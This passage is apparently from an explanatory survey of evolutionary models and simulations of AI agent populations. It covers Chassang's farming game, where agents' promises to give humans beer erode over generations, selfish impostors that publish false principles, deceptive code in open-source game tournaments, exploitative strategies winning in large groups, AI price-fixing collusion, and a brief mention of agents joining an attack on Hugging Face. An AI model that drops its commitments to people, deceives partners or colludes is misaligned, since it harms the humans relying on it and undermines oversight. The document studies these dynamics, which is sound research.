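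Chassang compares selfish agents with four kinds of aligned agent, which differ mainly in whom they will trade with.

| Type | Gives to humans | Trades with |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Nothing | Anyone |
| Altruist | A fixed share | Anyone |
| Enforcer | A fixed share | Agents that give to humans |
| Norm enforcer | A fixed share | Agents that give and are just as strict about their own partners |
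| Pragmatic enforcer | A share that depends on how common its type is | Only its own type when that type is common, otherwise anyone |

### Why a chain of rules unravels

Altruists lose to selfish agents because they trade with them. Enforcers refuse to, so a lone selfish agent among enforcers makes no beer and soon disappears. But enforcers are vulnerable to altruists. If an enforcer loses its rule about partners by mistake, it becomes an altruist. It still gives to humans, so the enforcers still trade with it, and it grows as fast as they do. If a few selfish agents are around, it has more partners than the enforcers do. Nothing stops altruists from becoming more common, and they give selfish agents someone to trade with.

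If the aligned agents give away half their beer, a selfish newcomer overtakes them once altruists make up more than half of the population, because it then trades in more than half of its meetings and invests everything it makes. An enforcer trades in nearly all of its meetings but invests only half of what it makes.

Biologists know this difficulty from research on punishment. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that people who punish cheats provide a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can enjoy for free. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, these free riders displace the punishers over time, and cheats can then return.

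Chassang proves that no population that relies on a finite chain of rules about whom to refuse can be evolutionarily stable while still giving to humans. Suppose enforcers refuse altruists too. An agent could then stop checking whether its partners refuse altruists, and nobody would punish it. Adding a third or fourth rule leaves the same problem, because no other rule protects the last one. A population of selfish agents, however, is stable. An altruist that appears in it grows more slowly than its neighbours, and an enforcer does even worse because it refuses to trade with any of them.

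Norm enforcers avoid this with a rule that refers to itself. They trade only with agents that share with humans, restrict whom they trade with, and require their partners to have a rule like this one. If an agent drops any part of the rule, the others stop trading with it. Chassang proves that a population of norm enforcers can drive out any rare mutant, because the mutant can trade only with the few others like itself.

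Refusing to deal with selfish AIs protects aligned ones only if agents can recognise one another's rules. Under one version of the norm in Chassang's model, agents reject every partner whose rules differ at all from their own, while under another they reject only partners whose rules are less strict in some respect. Two equally careful companies might word their agents' principles differently, and under the first version those agents would refuse to trade with each other.

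### The two-thirds tipping point

Norm enforcers can drive out selfish agents only while they are common enough to find one another. Let p be their share of the population and s the share of beer that they give to humans. A norm enforcer meets another with probability p and invests 1 − s of the resulting beer, so its fitness is (1 − s)p. A selfish agent trades only with other selfish agents, because the enforcers refuse it, so its fitness is 1 − p. The enforcers grow faster only if

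(1 − s)p > 1 − p

which means that p must be greater than 1/(2 − s). If they give away half their beer, they need more than two thirds of the population. At 70%, for instance, an enforcer invests an average of 0.35 units a round and a selfish agent 0.30, so the enforcers gain ground. At 60%, the figures are 0.30 and 0.40, and the enforcers shrink until they disappear.

A company whose agents hold 99% of the resources is far above this tipping point, so its agents could safely refuse to trade with a rival's. If they held only 60%, refusing to trade would speed up the company's defeat.

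Some human groups can start shunning cheats from a much weaker position. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) studies groups whose members can contribute to a common pool, which then grows and is shared out. Suppose one member of a group of five puts in 1 unit, the other four put in nothing, and the pool triples. If all five share the pool, the contributor gets back only 0.6 units. If it can exclude the others, it keeps all 3, so it comes out ahead if excluding each free rider uses up less than half a unit. Exclusion can therefore spread even when almost everyone cheats. A farm that refuses a partner gets no such reward, because the beer isn't produced without the trade.

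### Why repeated mutation favours selfish agents

Chassang's proof of stability covers the case where a few mutants appear once in a very large population. In a small population where mutants keep appearing, chance can push the selfish agents past the tipping point. The enforcers can also return by chance, but they need more luck because they have to grow from nothing to two thirds of the population.

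To compare the two, Chassang uses an approach called stochastic stability. He lets each type occasionally turn into the other, finds how much time the population spends in each state in the long run, and then makes mutation ever rarer. What matters in this limit is the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over. When farms are replaced one at a time, the chance for a selfish mutant among N − 1 enforcers is

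1/(2 − s)^(N−1)

and for an enforcer among N − 1 selfish agents it is

((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1)

With ten farms and s equal to one half, a selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts, while an enforcer takes over once in 19,683, which is 512 times less often. Smaller gifts to humans reduce the imbalance but don't remove it.

| Share given to humans | Enforcers grow above | Long-run time with all ten farms enforcing |
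|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 25% | 57% | 7% |
| 50% | 67% | 0.2% |

The imbalance grows with the population. With 100 farms, enforcers that gave away only 10% would hold every farm just 0.003% of the time.

However, if mutation were very rare, the enforcers would keep their position for longer than anyone could care about. In a population of 100 farms that give away half their beer, a single selfish mutant has about one chance in 270 quadrillion of taking over. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) similarly argues that chance can eventually let punishers take over a population of cheats, but the wait may be so long that there is no cooperation most of the time.

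Large populations are in more danger from frequent mutation. Suppose that 40% of farms are replaced each round and 4% of enforcers turn selfish. Selection removes selfish agents fast enough to hold them at about 14% of the population. If 5% turn selfish instead, selection removes selfish agents too slowly. Their share rises gradually at first, passes one third in round 27 and exceeds 90% by round 35. This collapse doesn't require bad luck, and there is little warning because most of it happens in the last few rounds.

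### Pragmatic enforcement

Ordinary enforcers are at the greatest disadvantage when they are rare, because they refuse most partners and still give away half of the little they make. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers avoid this by behaving like selfish agents while they are a minority. They start to shun others only when they make up at least half the population, and they start giving to humans only at some higher share, which must be at least the tipping point of 1/(2 − s).

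In one of Chassang's examples, aligned agents never grow more slowly than selfish ones, because they adjust their trading and giving to their share of the farms. With 40% of the farms, they trade with everyone, keep everything and grow as fast as selfish agents. At 70%, they trade only with one another but still give nothing away, so each invests 0.70 units to a selfish agent's 0.30. They begin to give at 85% and reach the full amount, half their beer, at 95%, when each still invests 0.475 units to a selfish agent's 0.05.

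Chassang proves that as mutation becomes rarer, such a population spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic. With the thresholds above and ten farms, the figure is about 99%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary enforcers.

He also calculated results for 30 farms with altruists as a third type. When one farm in a thousand mutated each round, agents that weren't purely selfish made up 99.2% of the population if the enforcers were pragmatic and about 0.5% if they weren't. With a mutation rate of one in ten, the figures were 66% for pragmatic enforcers, 35% for ordinary enforcers and 33% for norm enforcers. Pragmatic enforcement has a smaller advantage when mutation is frequent. The 66% also overstates how well people would do, because it includes pragmatic agents that give nothing while they wait to reach 85%.

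A rule that lets agents stop feeding humans whenever aligned agents are losing may preserve alignment in the long run, but people would have to survive those periods without that support, when they have the fewest other agents to turn to.

Refusing to deal with selfish AIs resembles an earlier proposal about human societies. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that punishers who coordinate can spread even when they are rare. But *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) argues that this fails if defectors can punish too.

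Chassang's model is open to the same objection, because its selfish agents will trade with anyone. If they refused to trade with pragmatic enforcers, a pragmatic agent would have almost no partners while its type was rare, just like an ordinary enforcer. In the example with ten farms, the share of time in which every farm is pragmatic would fall from 99% to 43%, and with 100 farms it would be 0.2%. Selection alone wouldn't favour such refusals, since a selfish agent that turns away a willing partner loses beer. But a rival that planned ahead might accept that loss to keep aligned agents from recovering.

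### What happened in the simulations

Chassang also simulated the game with a language model making the decisions. Each run started with 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. Every farm had a constitution, a numbered list of up to ten principles in plain English. The model read it whenever the farm had to plant, trade, divide its beer or revise its principles.

All the constitutions told farms to avoid rotten seeds, and all except the pragmatic one told them to return at least half their beer to humans, whoever their partner was. Enforcers also had to reject partners that didn't commit to returning at least 40%. Norm enforcers had to reject partners that didn't have their own rules for rejecting partners, "including a rule like this one".

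In each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them, so each position got a new farm about 40 times in a run. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only what had happened to that farm in the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole constitution.

A farm's constitution was its only memory, so it had to hold useful business knowledge as well as duties to humans. For example, red seeds might yield five units on one farm and one on another, and a farm could remember its own yield only by recording it in its constitution. Promises to humans usually weakened gradually, as they were softened, made conditional, merged with goals about growth, or replaced by notes about seeds.

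In the October version, Chassang ran each constitution ten times with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and ten times with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. He also made single runs with the older gpt-5-mini. The table gives the share of all beer that went to humans over the 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | gpt-6-luna | Qwen3-8B | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 25.2% | 22.1% |
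| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 34.4% | 42.1% |

The order is the same for all three models, so it probably doesn't depend on how one particular model behaves. But giving fell over time, which these averages don't show. With gpt-6-luna, altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers all began by giving about half their beer and ended up giving about 6%. Stricter rules delayed this loss of alignment but didn't prevent it.

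Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but not significantly more beer. If total output falls by 19%, humans gain nothing from an increase in their share from 21.6% to 26.7%. Each time a norm enforcer turned a partner away, both lost beer they could have made, and humans lost their share of it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the same drawback in human groups, where people who withdraw from free riders also lose the benefits of cooperation.

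In the runs with Qwen3-8B, humans received an average of 3,649 units from norm enforcers and 3,473 from ordinary enforcers. The gap of 176 units is smaller than the margin of 264 that Chassang gives for the ordinary enforcers' figure alone. With gpt-5-mini, the result depended on how the model revised a farm's list of principles. When it rewrote only existing principles, ordinary enforcers gave humans more (4,255 units against 3,792). When it could also fill empty places in the list, norm enforcers gave more (4,319 against 3,320).

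Pragmatic enforcers did better on both measures. With gpt-6-luna, they sent humans 33.0% of their beer, or 4,334 units, and Chassang finds the improvement over both other kinds of enforcer significant. Alignment still declined during the runs. In the gpt-5-mini runs, trade disputes also broke out at regular intervals, so the supply of beer to humans rose and fell. Chassang suggests that savings might steady the supply but hasn't tested this.

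These runs aren't a clean test of his theory, because the simulated agents were less pragmatic than the theoretical ones. Their constitution required them to give 50% when their partner promised to share with humans and 30% otherwise. They were to apply all their trading rules only if farms had returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the previous round, and otherwise to require only that a partner return something. In a selfish population, a pragmatic agent therefore still gave away 30% of its beer and refused partners that gave nothing, so selection continued to work against it. Agents that gave nothing while they were rare might have lasted longer, although humans would have received less in the meantime.

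### Can agents read one another's principles?

Refusing selfish partners works only if agents can recognise them. In the simulations with gpt-6-luna, farms could read each other's constitutions. The two simpler models had trouble interpreting them, so Chassang gave their farms summaries of what a partner had promised. In both cases, farms read the same text that guided their partner's behaviour.

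Outside the simulation, an agent could publish one set of principles and follow another. Suppose that a selfish agent can fool a fraction f of the norm enforcers it meets. While it is rare, it trades in a fraction f of its meetings and keeps all the beer, whereas an enforcer keeps 1 − s of nearly every trade. The impostor grows faster if

f > 1 − s

An impostor has to fool only half of the enforcers if they give away half their beer, but more than 90% of them if they give away 10%. With smaller gifts, enforcers can therefore make more mistakes without letting impostors win. This could matter more to humans than the size of each gift if agents would otherwise eventually give nothing.

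Developers do publish some of what agents would need to read. Anthropic uses a constitution in training its Claude models, and OpenAI uses a Model Spec in training its own, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Lawfare also cites Anthropic's report that training on its constitution improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But a document that shapes a model's behaviour on average doesn't show how an agent will act in a particular deal. The company that runs the agent may have added secret instructions, or the agent may have picked up others from its notes, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

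Chassang accepts that there is little guarantee that an agent will apply its published principles to every important decision, and that checking might require firms to reveal trade secrets. But he argues that people judge one another's character from past behaviour, without knowing one another's thoughts, and that agents could do the same. As a first step, he wants agents built on language models to post their broad principles publicly. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that fixed documents such as constitutions aren't enough, and that AI systems need to follow the shared judgements by which human groups decide what is acceptable. If she is right, agents would need something closer to a reputation system than a collection of published constitutions.

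Excluding selfish AIs takes effort. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, exclusion stops protecting cooperation if monitoring takes even modest effort, because members who leave the checking to others then do better than those who check. Norm enforcers could refuse to deal with anyone who stopped checking, but they couldn't tell an agent that followed this rule from one that published it and quietly ignored it.

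### Can selfish agents do without aligned partners?

Chassang's agents can't make beer alone, so being shunned by everyone is fatal. Most real agents would have alternatives. If an agent without a partner can still make a quarter of the usual amount of beer, enforcers that give away half of theirs need about 78% of the population to grow, instead of 67%. If a lone agent can make more than half the usual amount, shunning doesn't stop even a single selfish agent, because it keeps everything it makes and grows faster than the enforcers.

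A criminal group's agents would probably depend on others for computing power, customers and payment services, so refusals would hurt them. A government with its own chips, power stations and internal market could do without the company's agents almost entirely. Refusals would slow its growth only to the extent that trade with outsiders would have made it more productive.

Chassang notes that agents can discipline one another only if production remains spread among many of them. If a few integrated firms made everything themselves, nobody outside could punish them by refusing to trade. He thinks a few companies could supply most of the language models without this problem, because many agents could use the same model with different principles. But those agents would all depend on the few suppliers, and a change to one model could alter how millions of agents at once interpret their principles.

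### Would real principles change this quickly?

Chassang chose high rates of replacement and mutation to speed up evolution and make the simulations cheaper. A line of farms that survived a whole run would have had a principle rewritten from scratch about 25 times and its whole constitution revised 100 times. His results therefore don't show how many months or years alignment would last.

Slowing everything down equally would only delay the collapse, because the outcome depends on how often agents turn selfish compared with how often selection removes selfish ones. If enforcers give away half their beer, they can hold their position as long as fewer than about one of them turns selfish for every nine farms replaced. Companies could stay below this limit by copying principles exactly and allowing few revisions, much as they can check that copies of a model's weights are identical. Agents that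 rewrite their own instructions after every task could easily exceed it.

Chassang's mathematical model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that selfish agents turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish. He points out that a principle about humans can be weakened, qualified or forgotten in many ways, but few changes would restore it exactly. However, language models have learned about charity and business ethics from human writing, so they might sometimes reinvent such a principle.

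### What if people kept some control?

People in the farming game can't correct the agents once it has begun. This is the opposite of Ely and Szentes's model, in which people control the electricity but can't tell which machines deserve it. Most real systems are somewhere in between, and even occasional correction could make a large difference. In the earlier example where 5% of enforcers turn selfish each round, the selfish share reaches about 24% after 20 rounds. If people restored every agent's original principles every 20 rounds, the population would never reach the tipping point.

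People could also decide which principles survive. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a simulated society of six agents that gather resources, complete team projects and try to avoid elimination. A separate program proposes changes to the agents' rules, tests them and keeps those that do well on the designers' measure. An agent can't spread its own version of the rules by outgrowing the others. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, likewise treat alignment as dependent on agents' surroundings, and propose a framework for governing those surroundings.

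Hendrycks would doubt that people would use such control to protect alignment, since he thinks competition largely decides what they select. In the farming game, an owner who restored the old principles would give up half the farm's growth. Owners would have little reason to do this alone, but if a rule made all of them do it, none would fall behind the others.

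## How language models fare in evolutionary tournaments

Chassang's farms can turn a partner away before it does any damage, but in most research on cooperation, agents can't choose their partners and can only respond to a partner's past behaviour. Several researchers have entered language models in tournaments of this kind, in which successful agents multiply. Some found that cooperative agents usually win, and others found the opposite.

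### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the tournaments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the usual points, with the first player's score listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

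Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But two defectors get only 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

If the same two players meet for many rounds, each can punish the other for defecting. The best-known way to do this is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It beat far more elaborate strategies in tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980.

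Punishment works only if the game is likely to continue. If the game ends after each round with probability p, an average match lasts 1/p rounds. Two players who use tit for tat earn an average of 3/p points each. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/p. Constant defection therefore beats cooperation only if p is greater than one half.

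A tournament is evolutionary when strategies that score well get more copies in the next stage, much as in the replicator equation. In a population where everyone either plays tit for tat or always defects, tit for tat spreads only if its share of the population is above a certain threshold.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Tit for tat against itself | Constant defection against tit for tat | Share that tit for tat needs to grow |
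|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 14 points | 6% |
| 25% | 12 points | 8 points | 20% |
| 75% | 4 points | 5.3 points | It never grows |

The first two shares are far below the two thirds that Chassang's enforcers need when they give away half their beer. In this game, defectors do badly against one another, and cooperators don't have to give anything to humans.

### Language models against classic strategies

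*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested how language models respond to the chance that a game will end. The main tournaments had 24 agents, two for each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were fixed programs such as tit for tat, and the other two were language models from OpenAI and Google. Before every move, the researchers gave each model the points table, the chance of the game ending and the moves so far, and told it to maximise its total score.

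Every agent played every other agent. The researchers then multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result and kept the total at 24. The table shows the last of the five phases for the more advanced pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Chance of ending | Gemini: copies (cooperation rate) | GPT: copies (cooperation rate) | Most common strategy |
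|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (85%) | 3 (88%) | A program that guesses its opponent's strategy (7 copies) |
| 25% | 2 (77%) | 2 (87%) | None, as all twelve kept 2 copies |
| 75% | 16 (2%) | 0 (96%) | Gemini |

When most matches lasted only a round or two, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and took two thirds of the places. GPT cooperated more than ever and had disappeared by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit for tat that begins by defecting. Since the two survivors defect against each other and against their own copies, they would earn only about 1 point a round, a third of what cooperators could have earned.

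Gemini's ruthlessness did not give it this advantage in longer games. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini did badly against a program that never forgives a defection. Adaptability may therefore matter more than a general tendency to exploit opponents.

Forgiveness wasn't necessarily a weakness. In another tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Payne and Alloui-Cros added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most likely of the three models to resume cooperating after a partner exploited it. Claude grew from four copies to five, while Gemini rose to six and GPT fell to three.

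Small differences like these could be luck, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Rounding could also hide real differences, because a strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above average to gain a third. The lack of change at 25% therefore doesn't show that all twelve strategies were equally good. Gemini's success at 75% is more convincing, because the gap was large and the arithmetic of the game predicts it.

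### Agents that read each other's programs

In the tournaments above, an agent could judge its partner only by the partner's moves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play for them and let each side read the other's program. A program is better evidence of how an agent will play than a published list of principles, because the program chooses the moves.

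Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand such programs by showing them 239 human-written strategies and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. After the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, the best model answered correctly 88% of the time. This accuracy might be enough to shun selfish partners, since an impostor in Chassang's economy has to fool half of the enforcers if they give away half their beer. However, the people who wrote the test programs weren't trying to fool a reader, as an impostor would.

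The main experiment used Kimi K2, an open-weight model, with three different instructions. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents could mislead their opponents wherever it helped, and a third type only had to maximise its score. Each pair met for ten stages, and in each stage the agents wrote new programs after seeing their opponent's previous program and the results so far.

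Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage, then relied more on the opponent's past behaviour, which was apparently a more useful guide even when the code was fully visible.

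Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types could each form a stable population, so which one prevailed depended on the starting mixture. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coloured coins, the pure score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The researchers suggest that cooperators did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, whereas the coin game requires planning in space and time.

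These results are calculated from a fixed table of average scores. The agents rewrote their programs for a particular opponent, but they could not adapt as one type became more common.

### A cooperative bias in small populations

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a method for testing whether aggressive or cooperative agents would take over a population. A model writes complete strategies in words, and a language model then turns them into programs. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar applied this method to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

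Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. In every match of 1,000 rounds, an agent used a random strategy from the set for its attitude. A population had twelve agents, all based on the same model. At each step, a copy of one agent replaced another, and higher scorers were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times for each starting population, with and without a 10% chance that a move would accidentally be reversed.

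| Starting population | Accidental moves | Runs that aggressive agents won | Expected without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations of model and prompt. With equal numbers of each type and no accidents, cooperative agents won more often than either of the other two in ten of the twelve combinations. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the cooperative bias of earlier models has persisted.

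Aggression usually fails because it earns fewer points than cooperation. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents earned about 1.1 points a round against cooperative ones, because their opponents soon stopped cooperating. Cooperative agents earned 3 points a round with one another. In a population with four of each type, an aggressive agent would average about 1.1 points a round and a cooperative one about 2.3. Even if eight of the twelve agents were aggressive, an aggressive agent would average about 1.0 and a cooperative one about 1.6.

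Accidental moves reduce cooperative agents' advantage because they can start a cycle of retaliation between agents that would otherwise cooperate. Better aggressive strategies also reduce it. When Claude criticised and rewrote its strategies before playing, aggressive agents won 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%. Cooperative agents may therefore do well partly because models write poor aggressive strategies when asked for a quick answer.

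The count of ten out of twelve is less solid than the finding that aggressive agents do poorly. Neutral agents cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones, so chance often decides which of the two wins. With Claude's simplest prompt, each won 49% of the runs. The original method also had each model translate its own strategies into code, so the results reflected its programming skill as well as its attitude to cooperation.

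*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up from August, removed this second problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of four Chinese models. Cooperative agents came first in six of twelve combinations, but in nine of twelve when a DeepSeek model translated instead. Aggressive agents won 1% to 9% of runs under the simplest prompt. The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models.

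### Worse outcomes in large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who could choose one of six models and either an exploitative or a collective instruction. The models wrote strategies for three 20-round games, which the users' agents played in groups of 4 or 64.

In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a fund, which is doubled and split equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units instead of 1. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit only if at least half the players contribute. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much.

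After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their strategies. Each of the others copied another user's model and instruction, favouring users with higher scores, and then had a 10% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size. The percentages below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the final population achieved.

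| Game | Winning instruction, groups of 4 | Gain achieved | Winning instruction, groups of 64 | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative | 20% | Exploitative | 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative | 52% | Exploitative | 20% |
| Shared resource | Collective | 73% | Exploitative | 5% |

For each kind of run, the same instruction won all 100 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the exploitative instruction was usually the most successful model, because its strategies defected consistently and took advantage of agents that contributed.

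The finding that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes comes from a separate test, in which each model played only against itself. When every agent had the exploitative instruction in the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5 got the lowest possible score. Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, behaved almost the same whichever instruction it received. So newer models may do worse partly because they follow selfish instructions better. An agent that follows such instructions is aligned with its user, even though the group suffers. The test covered only six models, which also differ in size and training, so it can't show that newness itself is the cause.

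### Why the results conflict

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues, and leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains it. The studies also differ in several other ways.

| | Zúñiga Bolívar | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population | 12 | 512 |
| Players in each game | 2 | 4 or 64 |
| Rounds in each game | 1,000 | 20 |
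| Models in a population | 1 | 6 |
| Starting instructions | Aggressive, cooperative, neutral | Exploitative, collective |
| Copying | One agent at a time, without random changes | Most agents at once, with 10% random changes |

The number of players in each game probably matters more than the total population. With two players, an agent can punish a defector by defecting in return. In a group of 64, an agent that stops contributing barely affects the defector and also harms the other contributors. Players also get back less of what they contribute in larger groups. For each unit contributed, a player gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. Steady defection can therefore lose in a long two-player match but win in a large group.

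Cooperators are also more likely to be grouped together by chance when groups are small. If half of all agents are collective, a collective agent in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance of having only collective partners. In a group of 64 this almost never happens. Willis and colleagues think this helps explain why the collective instruction won the shared-resource game in small groups.

Group size can change behaviour even when nobody gains from defecting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of language models in a simple coordination game. Behaviour could change qualitatively as groups grew, according to the London university City St George's, so a test at one size may not predict the result at another.

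How agents copy one another could also favour exploitation in the larger study. Each generation, about 45 of the 512 users changed at random, which kept introducing exploiters into cooperative groups. In Zúñiga Bolívar's smaller study, an attitude that disappeared never returned. Users in the larger study could also switch to whichever model exploited others best, whereas Zúñiga Bolívar's populations never mixed models from different companies.

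The prompts in the smaller study favoured cooperation from the start. Neutral agents nearly always cooperated with others that did, so a population of four cooperative, four neutral and four aggressive agents effectively had eight cooperators and four aggressors. Willis and colleagues, by contrast, started with equal numbers of exploitative and collective users.

Longer games help cooperators too. Exploiting a partner once earns an agent 2 points more than mutual cooperation would. That gain is negligible when 3,000 points are available over 1,000 rounds, but it matters more when only 60 are available over 20 rounds. Agents that know when a game will end also have less reason to cooperate near the end.

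Model generation is a weaker explanation, since both studies used recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one of these conditions at a time while using the same models and prompts.

Results for one company's models don't carry over reliably either. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied a game in which agents decide how much to donate to others. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, however, an OpenAI model was the most cooperative of the four models.

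### Selection of prompts instead of models

These tournaments selected among existing models, instructions or written strategies, and none changed a model's weights. They show that a population's behaviour can change greatly without retraining, but not whether competition would make developers train less aligned models.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary tournament with 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded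 version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, but fell to 10% in the market that charged for text, although neither market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that showed their working were more accurate but also wrote more, and a typical agent in the second market initially lost about 200 units a round. The agents couldn't have planned these changes, because they had no memory and didn't know how the market paid them.

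This supports parts of two opposing positions. As Boudry and Friederich would expect, whoever set the payments largely determined which agents spread. But selection also removed a useful trait that nobody had meant to remove, which is closer to what Hendrycks fears. If careful behaviour takes extra work, a company that rewards its agents for keeping costs low could make them less aligned in the same way.

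Rewriting can also change behaviour without selection. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although this could have been chance because they did only ten runs. Vallinder and Hughes did not make this comparison, so the changes they observed might have come from how new agents wrote their strategies rather than from which agents survived.

### Cooperation and resources outside the game

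Cooperation among AIs can harm people. If two companies' agents set prices, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, tit for tat would help the agents maintain a cartel, and customers would be better off if the agents defected. Vallinder and Hughes give this kind of collusion as an example of cooperation that nobody should want. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face also cooperated with one another. None of the prisoner's dilemma tournaments has a human player whose welfare depends on the result, so a high rate of cooperation is weak evidence that humans would keep their share.

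Tournament scores also differ from resources in an open economy. The researchers set the points table in advance, and an agent can't steal computing power, find new customers or invest its winnings in better hardware. An agent that wins by exploiting its partners might lose those partners in a market where they can leave.

The fixed number of places also removes one of the main advantages of cooperation. Defectors filled all 24 places at the end of Payne and Alloui-Cros's harshest tournament. A population of cooperators could have earned three times as much but would still have filled only 24 places. In an open economy, higher earnings could pay for more agents. If a community of cooperators grew by 3% a month and a separate community of defectors by 1%, the ratio of cooperators to defectors would more than triple within five years. But the defectors could still catch up by exploiting the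 cooperators in trade or seizing their resources.
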